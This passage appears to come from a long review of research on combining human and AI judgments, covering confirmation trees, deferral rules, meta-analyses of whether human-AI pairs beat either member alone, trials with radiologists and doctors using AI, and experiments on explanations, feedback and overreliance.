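If the people and the AI are each 80 per cent accurate, the tree is 89.6 per cent accurate (0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128) and needs 1.32 human readings per case. Three people voting would be equally accurate but would need 2.32 readings per case, even if the third person voted only to break ties.

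With an AI that is 95 per cent accurate, the tree reaches 0.76 + 0.032 + 0.152 = 94.4 per cent, slightly worse than the AI alone. The tree overrules the AI only when both people reject its answer. When two independent people who are each 80 per cent accurate agree, they are right 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94.1 per cent of the time, so their joint veto helps if the AI is less accurate than that and hurts if it is more accurate.

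Berger and colleagues then applied the tree to six published data sets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether offenders would be rearrested. They tried the possible pairs of people for each case and compared the results with a majority vote of three people. The tree was more accurate on all six data sets, with gains ranging from 2.3 percentage points (rearrest) to 10.4 points (one of the skin cancer sets). It also used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgments.

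These savings are relative to using three voters. A clinic where one doctor now judges each case would need more readings with the tree, though it would probably make fewer mistakes. The tree was also less accurate than the AI alone in all six data sets, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than the people. Errors were correlated, which makes a second opinion less useful. The reason to use the tree in these tasks is therefore its guarantee that at least one person backs every decision.

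The tree also lets a manager choose which errors to avoid. If the AI flags every scan, one radiologist's suspicion is enough for a recall, and if it flags none, both radiologists must be suspicious. Settings in between trade missed cancers against false alarms. In each data set, at least one setting produced fewer of both than the three-person vote.

### Separate answers compared with advice

In a tree, nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with giving people the AI's advice. It used ten data sets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting false headlines. The tree did better on all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data.

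The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree. The last two columns show how often each arrangement reached the right answer in those cases.

| | Share of all cases | Person given advice | Tree's second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also missed many good corrections. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend and, when the AI was right, sided with it far more often. That person also endorsed more than half of the AI's errors, probably because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. From the rounded figures, the tree gains about 7.8 points in the first row and loses about 4.3 in the second.

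The tree's formula shows how much more often a person advised by the AI must accept its good corrections than its bad ones to match the tree's accuracy. If the people and the AI are all 80 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, the gap must be 60 percentage points. Across the ten data sets, people accepted 34 per cent of the good corrections and 20 per cent of the bad, a gap of 14 points.

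Four of the data sets included versions in which the AI explained its answers. The tree was still more accurate in 11 of these 16 versions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three were tests of detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, so a second person was close to guessing and could not settle a disagreement well.

The second person's skill also mattered in five data sets where the same people worked with and without advice. Berger and colleagues used these to group people by ability. The weakest third did 17 points better in a tree with a strong second person than with advice, but about a point worse if the second person was also weak. A hospital could therefore give first readings to junior doctors and disagreements to senior ones.

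The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, while each advised person worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from the extra reading rather than from keeping the answers separate.

### Why combining added so little on 1,886 questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested deferral on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual claims, long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions, as did more than 420 people without special expertise, who worked online, with several people answering each question. Xu and colleagues left out 300 factual questions that were too easy for the AI and used 40 per cent of the rest to set their thresholds, which left 952 for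 the test.

The AI alone answered 68.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best rules got 69.3 per cent. One of these rules used the people's answer only when their confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another. The gain over the AI alone is about four questions in 952, and the study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may be due to luck.

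The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even a perfect rule could have added no more than about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The actual rules missed nearly all of that gain because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. They left 93 to 99 per cent of the questions to the AI. On the deception questions, using its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones worked no better than chance.

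The results were similar on the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident. The AI got 37.7 per cent of them right and the people's majority 35.2 per cent. Choosing perfectly between the two would have given 53.3 per cent, but the best threshold rule reached 41.8 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these hard questions, each with a short explanation, and individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had answered correctly. Accuracy on the questions it had got wrong rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

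In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This helped with long documents but failed on all 17 deception questions. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI wrote smaller questions about gardening but none about whether anyone was behaving suspiciously.

Doctors or scientists might have caught more of the AI's mistakes in their own fields than these volunteers did, and a stronger AI would leave fewer mistakes to catch.

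### When people know their place in the rule

Calculations from recorded judgments don't account for how people might judge differently once a rule is in use. In a confirmation tree, the second person would know that every case was disputed and might guess what the AI had said. The first person might take less care, knowing that someone else would settle any disagreement. Under deferral, a radiologist left with mostly difficult scans might judge them differently than if they were mixed in with an ordinary day's scans.

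Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, checked how much such reactions matter by predicting the accuracy of several rules and then testing them on new people. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw these estimates and gave their own verdicts, so the researchers could measure how accurate people were at each level of the AI's estimate.

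From this they calculated that the AI should decide alone when it estimated the probability of truth at below 33 or above 69 per cent, and that people should decide the rest with its estimate shown to them. The table compares their predictions with the results of the second stage.

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when sure; people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
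| AI decides when sure; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3 per cent, so deferral achieved complementarity here with people who were actually working under the rule. Nearly all of the 1.6-point gain came from giving the right cases to people, since showing them the AI's estimate on those cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

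The predictions were close because they were based on judgments by people who had seen the AI's estimates. Predictions based on judgments made without the AI would have been less accurate. For the rule with three coarse estimates, the predicted accuracy would have been 61 per cent on statements the AI rated likely false and 74 per cent on those it rated likely true, while the observed figures were 73 and 78 per cent. People also adjusted their effort, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent chance.

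In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would still pass a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. They ran no new experiment, and assumed that people would respond to the new model's estimates as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's. They also assumed that the statements on which a stronger AI is still uncertain are no harder for people than those on which GPT-4o was uncertain.

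## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The experiment on Wikipedia statements was unusual because the AI decided some cases alone. In most experiments, the AI gives advice on every case and a person decides. To tell whether the pair achieves complementarity or only augmentation, researchers need three scores on the same task: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that reported all three. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. These yielded 370 comparisons because many tested several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways.

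### The average pair fell between its members

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages as a multiple of the spread in individual scores:

g = J × (pair's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples and is usually just below 1. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These values are in standard deviations, not percentage points. If a pair scores 69 per cent and the baseline 73, g is about −0.4 when the standard deviation is 10 points and about −0.2 when it is 20.

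The main analysis compared the pair with whichever member did better alone in the same experiment. The supplement gives three other comparisons.

| Pair compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The worse of the two alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

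On average, the combination of person and AI did better than the person alone (augmentation) but not better than both the person alone and the AI alone (complementarity). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI outscored about 74 per cent of people without it. The combination's shortfall against the better of the two working alone was smaller, equal to 2.3 points if the standard deviation is 10 points.

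On average, the human-AI pairs did somewhat better than AI alone, though the difference could be chance. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), described them as doing no better. The pairs could beat the AI on average and still do worse than the better of the person and the AI because people outperformed the AI in 121 of the 370 comparisons, and in those the pairs beat the AI by a wide margin.

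Choosing the better of the person and the AI after seeing their scores also biases the comparison slightly against the pair, because the higher score can be partly luck.

The average result is a poor guide to how any particular system will perform. In 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks, people and AI working together did better than either alone in 140 and did not in the other 175. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7 per cent of the variation between results is due to something other than sampling error.

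### Which experiments gained and which lost

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that went with gains or losses.

| Feature | Comparisons | Average g against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| People better alone | 121 | 0.46 |
| Deciding (choosing an option or giving a number) | 336 | −0.27 |
| Creating (open-ended content) | 34 | 0.19 |
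| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 |
| AI showed its confidence | 101 | −0.12 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 |

The differences for relative skill and for type of task were statistically significant. Those for explanations and confidence scores were not.

Relative skill made the largest difference. For example, Cabrera, Perer and Hong ran the bird and hotel-review tasks described earlier with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone were right 81 per cent of the time on birds and 55 per cent on reviews, and people working with the AI did better than either alone only on birds.

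Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the arithmetic behind the dominance trap could explain at least part of the pattern. If people and the AI made errors independently, the person would be right in 61 per cent of the bird cases where only one of them was right, but in only 31 per cent of such cases for reviews. People who kept their own answer in these cases would therefore be wrong much more often on reviews.

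Compared with working alone, people gained more from an AI that outperformed them (0.74) than from one that they outperformed (0.40). Even with the larger gain, people and the AI together did worse than the AI alone.

The result for creative tasks is less certain. It rests on 34 comparisons, and the average gain of 0.19 could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks probably is not. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But AI systems of that period were also weak at creating things alone. On creative tasks, the pairs beat the AI by 1.07 and people by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually better than the AI. Relative skill may therefore again explain part of the advantage of creative tasks.

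The findings on explanations and confidence scores come from comparing experiments that also differed in tasks and participants. Across these experiments, adding these features did not reliably produce complementarity, but a particular kind of explanation might still help in a particular task.

### How far the result can be generalised

In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance.

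| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients' physiotherapy exercises | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images, with the AI deferring some to people | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising online posts (score out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first experiment, therapists gave feedback on the features the AI used, and the AI then produced the assessment. In the third, people edited AI-drafted summaries. Two successes out of three are too few to show that dividing the work is better, and the average across these experiments was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence about advice but very weak evidence about other divisions of labour.

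The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, which weakens another possible objection, that the participants were mostly amateurs. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, took part in 164 of the comparisons. The supplement also classes 235 comparisons as involving experts, which is hard to reconcile with that number, since at least 29 comparisons would have to involve crowdworkers who were experts. The p-values in the expert and non-expert rows also don't fit the intervals beside them, so some entries may be swapped. This would hardly affect the main result, because the two averages are the same.

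A referee raised a different problem in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Hospitals and courts often keep a person involved to catch rare but very harmful errors, which barely affect a measure of average performance. A person and an AI together could therefore be slightly less accurate than the AI alone and still be safer. Vaccaro and colleagues agree and recommend measures that weight errors by their severity. However, the referee gave no evidence that people do catch the rare errors, and few of the experiments could have tested this.

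The age of the AI systems is a more obvious weakness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly involve systems that sort cases into categories. In 65 of the comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a real system.

### The same comparison with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the experiments. By October 26, 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the two alone. The average difference was −0.35, compared with −0.23 in the earlier set, and shrank to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments were left out.

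That second result comes from only 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the comparisons can therefore show augmentation but not complementarity. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which are usually published well after the models they test.

Language models did most of the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked a further sample. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. It found no wrong averages or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

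Experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI now show better results on both measures, and experiments in which the AI gave explanations now show larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as leads for new experiments because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. With generative AI, people and AI working alone perform about equally well on creative tasks, but the AI is clearly better at decisions, which fits the doubt about creative work.

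### What happens as the AI improves

A better AI tends to raise the pair's score, and in both meta-analyses people gained more from AI when it was the stronger member. But complementarity also becomes harder to achieve, because the pair has a higher score to beat and people must find errors that are fewer and often harder to spot. The referee for Nature Human Behaviour expected that pairs would rarely beat the AI on average performance as the technology progressed.

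In the experiment on 1,886 questions, combining people's answers with GPT-5-mini's added almost nothing to the AI's score, which fits that expectation. But the AI's lead over people varied greatly by task. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the AI scored 61.6 per cent and people 29.7. On one of the three deception sets, people were slightly ahead, at 83.3 per cent against 81.7. Xu and colleagues found that the two made different errors there, with people better at noticing manipulation and the AI better at noticing technical threats. People may therefore still have something to add on some tasks, even when an AI's average score is high.

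How people interact with the AI may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI, even one that scored below the typical person. The paper calls this synergy, but it compares the pair with people alone, so in the terms used here it is augmentation. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, which they could not have done by copying its answers. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave one-way advice, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the contrast does not prove that interaction made the difference, but it does suggest that experiments with one-way advice may understate what people and AI can achieve together.

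### How radiologists weigh an AI's predictions

Most experiments show only whether people and AI together did better or worse. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) also investigated why. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system trained on 224,316 X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability that a patient has each of several conditions, while radiologists normally also have the patient's history.

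Each radiologist worked under several of four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. Some read X-rays from different patients in each condition. Others read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. A third group read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. For every patient, the radiologists stated how likely a medical condition was and whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

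Few of these conditions have a definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the participants. Showing participants the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the patient's history did. The five experts had also seen the history, which may have made it easier for participants who saw it to match them. However, the main results held under several other ways of constructing the standard.

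The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident. These effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources:

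log(final odds) = b × log(strength of AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if the patient does not. Someone who combined the sources correctly would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (b below d), which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also showed the correlation neglect described earlier, because they treated the two sources as independent although both were based on the same X-ray.

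An invented case shows how these mistakes can occur together. A radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The AI's prediction is four times as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if not. If the prediction were independent evidence and the radiologist gave it full weight, the odds would rise to 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. With b = 0.5, they rise only to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, because the square root of 4 is 2. But if the AI has only picked up the same shadow that the radiologist saw, the probability should stay at 75 per cent, so the radiologist has moved too far despite underweighting the AI.

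Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone cannot make AI advice harmful in their model, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still benefits from it. The harm comes from treating the AI's evidence as new when it overlaps with what the person already knows. Simply urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make some decisions worse.

Open distrust does not seem to be the main cause of the underweighting. Before they began, the participants saw figures on the AI's performance and 50 example cases, and only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people who are responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute something of their own. This would fit the results, but the radiology experiment did not test it. The underweighting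 is not limited to radiologists, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation.

From these results, Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely best, although hospitals usually use such software this way. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own judgement, it would be best to show it to them in many more cases. The calculation applies to one older AI system and to radiologists with little practice in using it.

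### Doctors using language models on written cases

A language model can discuss a case and give reasons, so it might be easier to work with than a list of probabilities. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomized trial with 50 US doctors in late 2023. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

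Doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* observes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, and its adjusted advantage over doctors without it was 16 points. That estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30, because it rests on three attempts at each of six cases.

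One possible reason is that the doctors did not know how to get good answers from the model. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 before testing it alone, while the doctors had no training. Of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group, 16 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month. The doctors may also have kept to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

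Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial with 70 US doctors, using the same kind of cases and scoring but changing how the doctors used the model. The doctors pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, so they did not have to think of good questions. In one arm, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, doctors answered first using their usual sources, then received the AI's analysis with a summary of where doctor and AI agreed and disagreed, and could revise their answers.

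| Trial and arrangement | Usual sources only | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, free use of GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |

The first row gives medians and the others averages. Everett and colleagues report the AI's score as 90 per cent in their summary and 87 per cent in their results. The AI alone scored higher than either pair, but not significantly. The trial therefore shows augmentation but no sign of complementarity.

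The larger gains fit the idea that the doctors in the first trial had struggled to question the model, but they don't prove it, because a year had passed and the software was different. The doctors' baseline also came from their first answers in the doctor-first arm, so some of the improvement in that arm could come from thinking about each case a second time.

Whether doctors saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own answers made no significant difference to the overall score, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the doctor answered first, the AI's analysis raised the score on those parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both together, and the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis. A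 second opinion produced this way is less independent than it appears and may repeat the doctor's mistakes.

Results also depend on the kind of question. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat the patients in five written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those with only their usual sources (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. This is clearer evidence that AI can improve doctors' answers than the first diagnostic trial gave, which used the same model at about the same time. Doctors may find it easier to use an AI's suggestions when several answers are acceptable and they can add to their own list without removing anything.

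In the 2026 experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors diagnosed radiology cases with or without advice from a language model. Their accuracy was 5.0 percentage points higher with the model's standard answers and 2.5 points higher with a list of possible diagnoses than without advice, but neither difference was statistically significant.

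In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, doctors chose treatments for stroke patients. With the AI's support, the share of correct choices rose from 60.0 to 84.6 per cent among non-specialists and from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent among junior specialists. Expert specialists, who did better to begin with, showed no significant gain.

All of these trials used prewritten cases, so they left out questioning and examining the patient, when a doctor may learn things that the AI never receives. This could favour the AI when it works alone, and measuring by how much would require trials with real patients.

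## Experiments on explanations and other aids to judging AI advice

Many researchers hoped that explanations would help people decide which AI advice to accept. If software explains why it called a hotel review fake, a person might notice when the reasons are poor and reject the answer. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that explanations generally help, but it compared experiments that also differed in other ways. A better test is to give only some participants an explanation.

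### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that seemed to favour explanations, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants recruited online judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions.

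Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the software highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument in favour of the answer. Each condition had about 100 participants.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words. On all three tasks, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not improve accuracy further. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

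Poor explanations don't seem to have been the cause. In one version, a researcher rather than the software chose which phrases to highlight, and accuracy hardly changed. But on the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who used that version said the AI had helped them, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

The book reviews were a partial exception, because highlights raised accuracy on them by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw obvious mistakes learned to rely on the AI less.

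### What an explanation can contain

Feature highlights mark the parts of a case, such as words in a review or an area of a scan, that most influenced the AI's answer. If the case is a table of facts, they may show how much weight each fact carried. One way to calculate them is to delete a word and measure how much the AI's output changes. Other explanations are examples, such as photographs of similar birds whose species is known. Written reasons are sentences arguing for the answer, and cited evidence gives the person documents relevant to the question.

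Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. This is a serious defect for a developer debugging the model. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider it largely irrelevant for a person deciding a single case. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. For example, if software judges whether a reviewer liked a beer, an accurate report that it relied on the word "crisp" does not show whether its judgement is right.

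Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation made such checking possible. Grouping their list by kind of explanation gives these counts.

| Explanation | Allowed checking? | Results | Pair beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights or highlights | No | 20 | 1 |
| Similar examples | No | 1 | 1 |
| Written reasons | No | 3 | 1 |
| Written reasons | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Path drawn through a maze | Yes | 1 | 1 |

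The three successes in the upper rows, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, are doubtful evidence for explanations, because the human-AI pairs in those experiments also outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The split between the upper and lower rows is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after their results were published, and only five of the studies allowed checking.

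Their argument also implies that explanations can help little with many of the decisions for which people most want them. When an AI answers a factual question, it can quote a passage from a trusted encyclopedia, and the reader can check whether the passage contains the answer. But if an AI predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation can confirm the prediction at the time of the hearing.

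### Making checking cheaper than redoing the task

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but leaves the AI's mistakes in place, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

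Suppose, for illustration, that a hard maze takes 100 seconds to solve and 10 seconds to check using a path the AI draws as an explanation, and that the AI is right four times out of five. Someone who checks every path and solves only the mazes the AI got wrong spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 seconds per maze. If an easy maze takes 10 seconds to solve and 8 to check, the same method takes an average of 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 seconds, so the explanation saves no time.

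Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its path highlighted. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference in small or medium ones. The researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too. Among people who saw only the AI's answer, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones, which fits the idea that people accept advice to save effort.

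In the other experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A highlighted path, for example, is easier to follow than a written list such as "left, up, right". People accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid them more for right ones, and they put a higher money value on explanations in harder mazes.

These mazes were an unusually favourable test of explanations because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. A language model, by contrast, can give a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. Even in the mazes, a path through a wall showed only that the AI's route was invalid, so the person still had to find the right exit.

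### Learning from feedback

People might also learn from experience which explanations accompany wrong answers, but for this they need outcome feedback, which tells them the right answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found such feedback in only ten of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical experiment had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

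They then re-estimated how well the pairs had performed compared with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The figures are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

With explanations but no feedback, the pairs clearly did worse than the better member. With both explanations and feedback, they seem to have done better, although the interval includes zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

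Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish that feedback caused the difference. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so those with feedback may have done better for other reasons. When Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, accounting for one other feature at a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. But the estimate for explanations with feedback is based on 24 comparisons from four papers.

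In one of these four papers, Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had been right. They deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to the participants', which makes complementarity easier to achieve. Participants who got feedback and a confidence score did just as well as those who also got an explanation. This counts somewhat against the idea that feedback makes explanations useful, though people might need more than 50 reviews to learn.

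Feedback also has to be prompt and accurate to be much use. A radiologist who finds out a year later that a scan contained a cancer will hardly remember what the software had highlighted. In three data sets that recorded every decision in order, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow the AI where it was better only when the cases offered useful signals.

### Used cars and fact-checking

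Neither account gives much reason to expect that explanations will help people judge better when they can't easily check them and get no feedback on them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 240 people who had experience of buying or valuing used cars. Each participant saw 16 German listings, with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave correct advice on 75 per cent of the listings.

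Half of the participants saw one overall answer. The other half saw "decomposed" advice, which added one answer based only on the photographs and another based only on the technical details. Some participants in each half also received written explanations.

| Advice | Right decisions | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall answer, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
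| Decomposed | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Decomposed, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 points with a single answer and by 3.8 points with decomposed advice. Mishra and colleagues call this an increase in appropriate reliance because they count every right decision as appropriate. The gain came from people accepting more of the right advice, not from spotting more of the AI's mistakes. They made corrective overrides on 40.0 per cent of the wrong answers without explanations and on 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Accepting every answer would have scored 75 per cent, more than any of the four groups achieved, so almost any push towards agreement would have helped.

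Decomposing the advice reduced corrective overrides, in which people reject wrong advice, from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. The whole effect came from listings on which the two partial answers agreed, where showing them cut these overrides from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When the partial answers disagreed, showing them made no difference to people's decisions. Agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen listings on which the AI was right equally often whether its partial answers agreed or not. Both answers also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

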